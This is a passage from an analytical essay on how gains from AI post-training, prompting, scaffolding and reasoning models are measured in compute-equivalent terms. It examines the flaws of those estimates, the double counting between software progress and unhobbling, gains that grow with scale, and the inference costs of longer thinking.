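A large CEG can mean that a technique raises scores a lot, or that extra training compute raises them only a little. In the formula 10^(d/k), d is the number of points the technique adds and k is the number gained from a tenfold increase in compute. A technique that adds 20 points has a CEG of 100 if k is 10, and 10,000 if k is 5.

This problem arose with Minerva. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a family of language models, on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical symbols that ordinary text cleaning removes. On two difficult benchmarks, the Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion, which gives a minimum CEG of 67. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to get a more exact figure and estimated a gain of 1,700 on MATH. With majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most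 common answer, the estimate rose to 1,200,000.

A million-fold gain is not believable. Training PaLM's smallest model took roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP, counting six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Multiplying that by 1,200,000 gives more than 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Nobody knows what PaLM would score on MATH at that scale, and extending the straight line that far is not a reliable way to estimate it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Minerva figures seem implausibly high and say that the log-linear model probably doesn't describe how scores rise. On two easier benchmarks, the same fine-tuning with voting gave gains of only 6-fold and 12-fold.

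The formula can also understate a gain. For a second estimate of chain of thought's effect, they used models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score on Aqua, a set of algebra problems, by more than 10 points. But without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. They dismiss the 0.05 as meaningless.

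The rest of that second estimate weakens the case for unhobbling more. The original figure of more than 9 for chain of thought came from PaLM, whose largest model was trained on too little text for its size. That made additional compute look less useful than it was, and so made chain of thought look better. With the other models, which were probably less undertrained, the gain on seven benchmarks ranged from 1.2 to 2. The tasks were also less mathematical, which explains some of the drop, although the gain on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, was only 1.3. Aschenbrenner's "more than tenfold" for chain of thought might hold for maths, but these results give little support for extending it to reasoning in general.

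### Tasks that a bare model cannot do

Some techniques let a model do something that no amount of pre-training would allow. A language model with no tools can't synthesise a chemical, for example, but Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-4 searches the web, reads the documentation for laboratory equipment and writes the code that runs it. A larger model without tools would still score zero on such a task, so there is no C′ and the CEG is undefined.

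This is why the survey has so few CEG estimates for scaffolding. It lists an agent that explores Minecraft and saves the programs it writes as reusable skills, and a scaffold called Parsel that breaks a programming problem into smaller functions. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in a set where earlier systems solved at most 14.5%. Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for either. They suggest comparing agents with each other instead of with bare models, but in 2023 there was little data for such comparisons.

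The CEG works best for techniques that raise a model's score on tasks it could already partly do, such as chain of thought on school maths, and worst for the step from chatbot to agent, which Aschenbrenner thinks will matter most. So the survey's figures can support his view that small fixes have been worth about an OOM each, but they can't measure the gain from turning a model into a remote worker.

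### The same technique at different scales

A CEG can also change with the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues define it as the extra compute a plain model would need to match the improved one. They note that it could equally be defined as the compute a developer saves by using the technique to reach the same performance. The two definitions give the same answer only if the technique is equally valuable at every scale, and often it isn't. Tool use, like chain of thought, helps larger models more, and the small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn it at all.

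In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function of compute instead of a single number. They trained small language models built on the Transformer, the design behind today's large models, and on the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly undemanding level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level.

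Their experiments cover pre-training, but the same probably holds for post-training. Anson Ho writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2. Most of the models in the 2023 survey were about the size of GPT-3 or smaller. Davidson and colleagues avoid applying their figures to bigger models, so a forecaster who uses 5 to 30 times for 2027 models is making an extrapolation that they did not.

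### Adding the gains together

The most serious gap for forecasting is the lack of a rule for combining the gains from different techniques. Multiplying them gives absurd totals. The gains from solved examples in the prompt (26x), chain of thought (9x) and a verifier (26x) multiply to about 6,000x. That would be nearly 4 OOMs, as much as the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The three figures also come from different benchmarks.

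The Minerva results suggest that gains combine irregularly. Majority voting multiplied the gain from fine-tuning by about 700 on MATH but only by 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, though both figures depend on the doubtful straight-line fit. The evidence from AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, is clearer because its developers reported the solve rate after each of six additions. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the additions raised the solve rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of them produced almost all of the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score.

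Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as developers add more techniques for the same task, so that the combined gain is well below the product of the individual gains. They say they don't have enough data to test this, because few papers report results for techniques both separately and together. The combined gains they found were the largest in the survey, including more than 220 for WebGPT when it also chose the best of several answers. But they doubt each of those estimates, so they give this result little weight.

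Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from separate pre-training improvements multiply. They changed one part of a small model's design or training method at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters) or the way it represents word order, and measured each gain. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave a gain of 7.9. In OOMs that is 0.9 instead of 1.3, so adding up the separate gains overstated the total by almost half. Post-training techniques could combine better or worse than this, but it would be surprising if they combined much better, because many of them do similar jobs, such as giving the model more chances to catch a mistake.

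Aschenbrenner's comparison of unhobbling with algorithmic efficiency depends on how much the gains from different techniques overlap. If two or three techniques, each worth 5 to 30 times the training compute, add up on the same tasks, the gain from unhobbling would be at least about as large as the gain from algorithmic efficiency. If they mostly overlap, the total might be barely larger than the gain from the best technique alone. We can't tell from the survey which is the case.

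### How Davidson and colleagues defend the measure

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems but argue that many noisy estimates can still be informative together. They conclude from the survey as a whole that cheap techniques can give improvements that would otherwise take one or two OOMs more pre-training compute. They add that researchers can run experiments to find the most misleading cases, such as benchmarks where compute hardly helps, and then correct or exclude them. They also say that a technique with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark is not as useful overall as five times the training compute, which improves a model much more broadly.

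Averaging the estimates helps if their errors are random, but several of the errors probably aren't. As Davidson and colleagues note, researchers who invent a technique choose the benchmarks used to demonstrate it, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. The undertrained PaLM models also bias the estimates upward, as does keeping the highest gain on each benchmark. Collecting more estimates of this kind would not remove the bias. Other errors bias the estimates downward, because many of the figures are minimums and larger models might gain more. It is hard to say which bias is larger, but the one technique Davidson and colleagues estimated twice, chain of thought, had a much lower estimate the second time.

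Better evidence would come from controlled experiments that use one family of efficiently trained models and benchmarks chosen beforehand, and vary only the technique. Davidson and colleagues recommend running such experiments and tracking how the best combined gain grows from year to year. They expect useful new enhancements to keep appearing, but don't estimate how quickly.

### The gain from reasoning models

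In September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted under the name "test-time compute overhang". The release is also close to a fair test of his idea, because he had named the handicap in advance and o1 probably started from an existing model, GPT-4o.

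In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published an estimate of the gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They used the CEG but fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises steeply and flattens again near the top, instead of a straight line. A sigmoid suits benchmark scores because they can't exceed 100%, whereas a straight line eventually does. Small slopes are still a problem, though, because near the top of the curve a few extra points correspond to a great deal of compute.

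Ho and Berg fitted the curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the training compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the training compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built from. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, o1 at its highest reasoning setting had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. They estimate that the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the originals, so very little of the gain came from a bigger training run.

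They repeated the calculation on two sets of competition maths problems and for other versions of o1 and its successor o3. Anthropic's Claude was the only other model family with enough data, and for it they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

That puts a new training method at about 1 OOM, in the middle of the range for individual techniques in the 2023 survey, but reasoning helped on many more tasks. Ho and Berg looked at every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection for which they had both reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts. About 10% showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, reasoning models scored more than 5 percentage points higher.

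The tasks with little gain included guessing where a photo was taken and writing short fiction. Ho and Berg think reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in maths, because developers can reward the model for being right. But reasoning models also did well on a benchmark of open-ended answers, where they beat GPT-4.5, which was probably trained with more compute and had a reputation for good writing. The 10% figure may also be too low for real work, since most benchmarks have short, checkable answers and reasoning might not help with a task like writing a difficult letter.

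They also say the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That looks too generous in light of later work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, though they extrapolated from much smaller models. They measured how well a model predicts text, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

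### Training or longer thinking

Reasoning models are better partly because of their training and partly because they write much more before answering. Ho and Berg separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its "extended thinking" on or off. Any gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with it off comes from training, while the gain with it on includes both effects. Dividing the second gain by the first gives the contribution of longer thinking.

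They found a roughly even split on the logarithmic scale. If the total gain is a factor of 10, training and longer thinking each contribute a factor of about 3.2, since the two multiply. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain they credit to training may come from longer answers. With extended thinking on, its output grew by another 10 to 20 times. The total gain also depends on how long the user lets the model think, so it has a definite size only for a given token budget and running cost.

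Ho and Berg list several other weaknesses. They had few models to fit the curve to, and the models may have seen some of the test questions in training. The curve also attributes all the improvement from one GPT model to the next to more compute, although OpenAI was improving its algorithms at the same time. This overstates the effect of compute and so underestimates how much is needed to match o1, which means the true gain could be higher than their estimate. They consider the figures highly uncertain, but strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. The lack of gain on 10% of benchmarks and the 5-point gains on most others seem more reliable than the tenfold multiple because they don't depend on the curve.

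### Estimates from 2026

No one appears to have published a better estimate of this kind since. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter includes a table of estimates of software progress, with only three entries for post-training: the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models, and a figure of 3 times a year from Anthropic's safety policy. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its publications on the subject, runs to September 2026 and includes no later study of the gain from reasoning. Ho explains that developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

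Of the three figures, only Anthropic's is a rate. A threefold gain per year is about 0.5 OOMs, the same as Aschenbrenner's rates for compute and for algorithmic efficiency. If the estimate is right, it supports his claim that the three sources are about equal, but Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might follow from very fast AI progress, includes the estimate in its account of how quickly AI is improving. It notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023, which is a short period from which to infer a yearly trend.

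Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) leaves out training compute. It tracks four measures of AI ability over time and tests which of eight kinds of curve best predicts later results from earlier ones. On three of the measures (a general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks), the best description is two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

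A single multiple such as 10 could describe the jump but not the steeper trend that followed. The researchers also can't attribute either change to reasoning alone, because within a few months developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more compute at test time and trained them to write out their reasoning.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers.

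## The view that unhobbling is part of ordinary software progress

In Aschenbrenner's scheme, the Transformer is a gain in algorithmic efficiency and reasoning training is an unhobbling. Anson Ho of Epoch AI counts both as software progress, which he defines in his February 2026 newsletter as better algorithms or data that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. The stage at which the improvement is made doesn't matter. For example, one laboratory might reach 60% on a science test by filtering its training text, and another by adding reasoning training. If each saves nine-tenths of the compute, each has made a tenfold gain.

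One reason to merge the categories is that the same skill can come from unhobbling in one model and from better data in another. A model that has learned to reason at length can write out worked solutions, and a developer can then train a smaller model on them (distillation). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) accordingly lists distillation "from more 'thinking' time to less" as a data improvement. A commenter on the post raised a similar problem with reinforcement learning. The tasks that developers write for it are a kind of data, but they would be useless without the training method, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused more of the gain.

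Ho's category does not cover everything on Aschenbrenner's list, though, because Ho concentrates on training and mostly sets aside progress in how people run models. RLHF and reasoning training fit his definition easily. A prompt or a scaffold fits only if a forecaster converts its benefit into training compute, and that conversion has all the difficulties of the compute-equivalent gain.

### How fast software improves

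Ho's best guess is that software progress, including post-training, cuts the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 10 each year. His 80% credible interval runs from 2 to 50, and he says his guess could easily change. The central estimates he collected range from 3 to about 20 per year, with error bars spanning about 1.1 to 300. That span is wide enough that software could be anything from a negligible source of progress to the largest one.

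The error bars are so wide because researchers have to work backwards from the models companies happened to release. They need each model's training compute, capability score and release date, and companies often keep the training compute secret. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. With only a few models, the estimate can be far off. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about 5 times less training compute. Extrapolating that one-month gain to a year gives an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

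Other researchers fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. This makes better use of the data but relies on more assumptions. In one such study, Ho assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given moment, which he now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill pointed out the problem and showed that the true growth rate could be up to 9 times slower than estimated.

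Ho still thinks that "several times per year" is right, because different methods all give fast rates. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

If efficiency improved tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But this saving is partly due to accounting, since researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

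He also admits that none of the estimates he collected fully capture post-training, a gap he calls "especially egregious" now that reasoning training is so important. Researchers have therefore done the least to measure post-training, which is the part of software progress that overlaps most with unhobbling.

### Double counting

Whether a forecaster can add unhobbling to an estimate of software progress without double counting depends on how the researchers measured capability. Many studies use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss reflects almost none of the gains from unhobbling. Access to a web browser doesn't change how well a model predicts the next word of a news article, and RLHF trains the model to write what people like rather than what the web contains. So if researchers find that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls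 by a factor of 3 each year, a forecaster can add a separate figure for unhobbling.

When researchers compare the benchmark scores of released models, the trend already includes the gains from RLHF, reasoning training and practice with tools, because a 2025 model has already had all three. For example, a comparison between GPT-3, a base model, and gpt-oss-20b, which had reasoning training, includes the gains from that training.

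Counting unhobbling twice can cause a large error. Suppose a forecaster takes Ho's rate of 10 times a year, which is 1 OOM, and adds 0.5 OOMs a year for unhobbling. Over four years that makes 6 OOMs instead of 4, so the forecast of effective compute is 100 times too high. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and leave out unhobbling by treating a loss-based rate as the whole of software progress.

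Aschenbrenner avoids double counting here. His 0.5 OOMs a year for language models, or about 3 times, comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used loss and covered only pre-training. Anthropic's informal figure for post-training is also 3 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 9, very close to Ho's best guess for all software progress. On those numbers, pre-training and post-training each contribute about half, roughly as Aschenbrenner claimed. The match is weak evidence, because Ho's interval is wide enough to fit almost any split.

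Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, without post-training. Loss was not comparable between models trained on different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth 12 times the compute and better recipes 3.7 times. These figures come from benchmarks but contain no unhobbling, because the models had no post-training. The use of benchmarks is only a rough sign that models had post-training.

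The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for limits on AI development. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the least compute needed to reach each level of capability fell. The median estimate was a 16-fold reduction per year. A weighted average, with weights MIRI chose by judgement, was about 60-fold. MIRI's forecast for the following year is lower than that average, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

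These estimates measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match an existing capability. Followers have an advantage because they know the goal is reachable and can train on text written by the leading models. The best models could be improving much more slowly. MIRI also scored reasoning models at their highest effort setting, while its compute figures mostly cover pre-training, so some of the measured efficiency comes from post-training and longer thinking that the figures leave out. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts the method is reliable, agrees that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

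| Estimate | Rate per year | How the researchers scored models | Gains from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Loss | Left out |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.1 times | Loss | Left out |
| Patel and Han | About 1.6 times | Easy benchmarks, base models only | Left out |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 times (2 to 40) | Capabilities of released models | Partly included |
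| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times (2 to 50), or 10 to 20 by other methods | Index of many benchmarks | Partly included |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times, catch-up only | Index of ten benchmarks | Partly included |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | Judgement | Included |

The estimates that leave out post-training are all 3 times a year or lower, and most of the others are higher. Post-training gains of a few times a year would produce this pattern, but the studies also cover different years, and distillation became more common in the later years.

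### Why the order matters

Even a forecaster who avoids double counting may not be able to say how much of an improvement came from unhobbling. Suppose a small model and a large one take the same test, with and without chain of thought, and get these invented scores:

| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 12 |
| Large model | 20 | 50 |

The total improvement, from the small model without chain of thought to the large model with it, is 40 points. If the forecaster adds chain of thought first, it adds 2 points (10 to 12) and the larger model adds the other 38 (12 to 50). If the forecaster scales up first, the larger model adds 10 points (10 to 20) and chain of thought adds 30 (20 to 50). Both calculations are correct. Chain of thought alone adds 2 points and scaling alone adds 10, and the remaining 28 appear only when the two are combined.

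Converting points into compute makes the difference look even bigger. Suppose the large model had ten times as much training compute as the small one, so that a tenfold increase adds 10 points without chain of thought. By the usual formula, chain of thought is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(2/10), or about 1.6, on the small model and by 10^(30/10), or 1,000, on the large one.

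A forecaster could average the two orders, which gives 16 points to chain of thought and 24 to scale. Economists use a similar method, the Shapley value, to split joint gains. The average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't predict what either change would do next. Real data also seldom fill all four cells of the table. Developers tend to discover a technique on their largest models and have little reason to test it on small ones later, so the available results usually show the order that credits the technique with more of the gain.

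How much this matters depends on how strongly the improvements interact. Patel and Han found weak interaction between data and training recipes. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection of text explained 88% of the variation in their models' scores, and the other 12% includes noise as well as interaction. This suggests that one could credit data and recipes separately without worrying much about the order.

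Their compute figures combine less neatly. The separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times multiply to about 44, but the models with both improvements gained 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. So gains that nearly add up in points can still overlap a good deal in compute, the unit forecasters use. Both are also improvements to pre-training, whereas chain of thought, which does little for small models, probably interacts with scale much more strongly than cleaner web data does.

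### Gains that grow with scale

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, although the Transformer is not usually considered an unhobbling. In an earlier version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues estimated this advantage at 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The current version's figures are slightly higher. In the earlier version, the advantage grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about 2.6.

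The cause is that the two architectures' losses fall at different rates as compute increases. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss is unavoidable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the rest falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Because of this small difference in exponents, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute for a Transformer but about 31,000 times for an LSTM. The Transformer's lead in compute efficiency therefore grows 18-fold with each halving.

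This changes what a measured rate of algorithmic progress means. If a laboratory adopts the Transformer and then only trains larger models for seven years, its models get more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, even though its algorithms haven't improved. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays a constant factor of 2 above that of ordinary Transformers.

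Gundlach and colleagues used the difference in slope to explain most of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At small scale, they could account for only about a 76-fold gain, even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data, mixture of experts and tokenisation (how a model splits text into tokens). Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute raised the total to 3,360-fold. About 88% of that total, measured in OOMs, came from two changes that become more valuable with scale, the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text.

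The weak point is the extrapolation, since they trained models with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and estimated gains at more than 10²². Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to a quarter in either direction varies the total between 485 and about 36,000, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. The general finding looks more reliable than the specific total, and Ho, who led the study they were trying to explain, accepts it. He now says almost all the existing estimates, including his own, were misleading.

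Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort improvements by the same property. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at high compute but does little, or even harm, at low compute. They estimate from published results that the Transformer was equivalent to a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute, and they class it as compute-dependent.

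They also trained small language models at two sizes. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. One of them, FlashAttention, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so part of that gain is not a saving in FLOP. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. That fits the definition of compute-dependent, but the evidence for large gains from these techniques still comes from other people's papers.

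Josephson (2025), one of the study's researchers, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances have historically accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain. He also says that the team measured loss and left out chain of thought, RLHF and other post-training, so the study can't show whether unhobbling also depends on scale.

In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought says it is rather likely that post-training techniques depend strongly on scale, but that there is no conclusive evidence. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding a model's successes, so a model that almost never succeeds gains little from it. Researchers have also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the Transformer changes with compute, but no one has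 measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with pre-training compute. That would be difficult because reasoning training comes after several other stages that also affect the result.

Algorithmic gains, like gains from unhobbling, would then depend on scale. This weakens the idea of three separate sources of progress, because some of the gain credited to algorithms, and probably some of the gain credited to unhobbling, would not have appeared without more compute. Forethought estimates, from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, that algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did, but only 155-fold if compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

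### What "algorithmic progress" contains

Unlike Ho, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, splits software progress into smaller parts. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model, but his list is useful because he considers whether each part could sustain an exponential trend.

The core learning algorithm includes the network's design and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Byrnes thinks the Transformer was a very large advance, but that everything since 2018 apart from the 2022 correction adds up to less than a tenfold improvement, or about 30% a year. He separately categorizes the innovations that made long context practical. The original Transformer needed so much memory for long texts that chips sat idle most of the time. A 2019 redesign fixed this but made the models somewhat worse, and later versions recovered most of the loss. He considers these innovations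 very important but can't quantify them.

Another part is optimisation, which means making a particular training job run efficiently on a particular set of chips. Engineers might make a careless first version 20 times faster, but they can't keep doing so, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Better data is a separate part, and Byrnes thinks it improves both the performance of the best models and the efficiency of small ones.

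Byrnes puts RLHF, long reasoning, tools and interfaces, and the ability to handle images in a final group, "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This group is close to Aschenbrenner's unhobbling. Byrnes doesn't consider it minor, but he says that well-known claims about exponential gains in efficiency have little to do with it. The 2024 Epoch AI estimate used loss, which these techniques barely affect. The other claim he examines is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. In the same essay, Amodei treated reasoning training separately, as a shift in the paradigm. This division resembles Aschenbrenner's between "within-paradigm" and "paradigm-expanding" gains.

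Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves another kind of double counting, between software and compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization falls to 40%. Engineers bring it back up to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in its algorithms. But an outsider who already counts the new chips at full speed would count part of the gain twice by also including the engineers' work. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training than he does, and that he may have misread Amodei.

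A commenter on the post disputed the last group, arguing that RLHF and reasoning training can be expressed as efficiency because a small model with them can match a much larger base model. The compute-equivalent gain is based on the same reasoning, which seems right for these two techniques, at least on some benchmarks. Byrnes replied that he was asking only whether the published exponential claims included them. The two positions are compatible, since researchers can convert many unhobblings into units of compute even though most of the standard trend figures for pre-training do not include them.

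Byrnes also applied his categories to nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy says he matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The original cost about $43,000 to train, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that this difference could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the example shows only that his account is possible and that costs can fall this much without any unhobbling.

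### What a separate category still marks

A defender of the category can accept most of these arguments and still reply that unhobbling is distinctive because outsiders can make these gains cheaply after a model's release. A programmer who has never seen a model's parameters can write a better prompt for it or build a scaffold around it, whereas changing the architecture or using cleaner training text requires training a new model. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer because outsiders can improve a model after its release.

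Software progress lowers costs for outsiders too, but more slowly. At Ho's rate of 10 times a year, matching GPT-4 a year later would take about $5 million of training compute instead of roughly $50 million. That is still far too much for most people, and it requires a team that can train a model. When someone publishes a good scaffold, outsiders can use it to improve the original model the same day.

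Aschenbrenner's list doesn't quite fit a division based on who can make the gain. Outsiders can rarely give a model a longer context, and they can apply RLHF only if the developer lets them train the model or publishes its parameters. Distillation is fairly cheap and outsiders can do it after a release, but it counts as an improvement in data. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months. A category defined on that basis would drop long context and perhaps include some distillation. This would make it closer to the "post-deployment enhancements" of Anderljung and colleagues than to unhobbling as Aschenbrenner defined it.

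The distinction matters most for rules that limit training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's drafters worry that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that if most algorithmic gains depend on scale, the cap would work better than the drafters feared, because smaller training runs would produce smaller gains. But the cap would not stop people from building better scaffolds for existing models.

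## The view that the gains are paid for with more computing

A scaffold can be cheap to build but expensive to run, because it may call the model dozens of times for a single task. Longer thinking also raises running costs. Davidson and colleagues recorded that chain of thought multiplied running costs by 10 and a verifier multiplied them by 200, but the compute-equivalent gain leaves these costs out.

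Toby Ord has made the fullest case that these costs matter for forecasts. He argues that much of the progress since late 2024 that looks like low-cost unhobbling depends on extra compute. Developers use some of it for reinforcement learning after pre-training, and developers and their customers use the rest each time the model works on a task.

### Splitting the gain from reasoning

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had divided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain roughly evenly between reasoning training and longer thinking. They did not adjust for the longer answers that the model wrote even with extended thinking off. Ord made the adjustment in an October 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. (Inference means running a trained model, so inference scaling is the use of more test-time compute.)

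He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line. He used the line to estimate what the model would score if its answers were as short as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Any lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet that remains at that length comes from training alone, and the rest comes from writing more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same answer length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
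|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, and on GPQA Diamond more than 10 times as many. The 92% is probably too high, because scores can't go below zero and so the straight line must bend somewhere. Ord tried S-shaped curves instead and still found that training alone gave by far the smaller gain. But all three results come from one pair of models, and like Ho and Berg, he assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. If Anthropic made other improvements, the share from reinforcement learning would be even smaller.

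The 28-point gain on MATH needed both the training and the tokens, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not learned to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. The percentages therefore don't mean that longer thinking could have produced most of the gain by itself. This is the problem of order again, and dividing the credit is partly a matter of convention. The extra cost doesn't depend on that convention, since anyone who wants the 28 points has to pay for the longer answers each time.

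### What reinforcement learning buys

The first round of reasoning training was very cheap. Ord estimates that it raised the total cost of training by about 1%. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, he asks what happens when developers do much more of it. (RL stands for reinforcement learning.)

Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. They show how o1's score on AIME, a maths competition, rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used at test time. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each graph covers about a 100-fold increase. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement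 learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

A chart from the launch of o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing that scaling reinforcement learning by four orders of magnitude raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. Ord also compared released models. OpenAI used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as his rule would predict. He sees the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but that comparison adds little because he doesn't know how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5.

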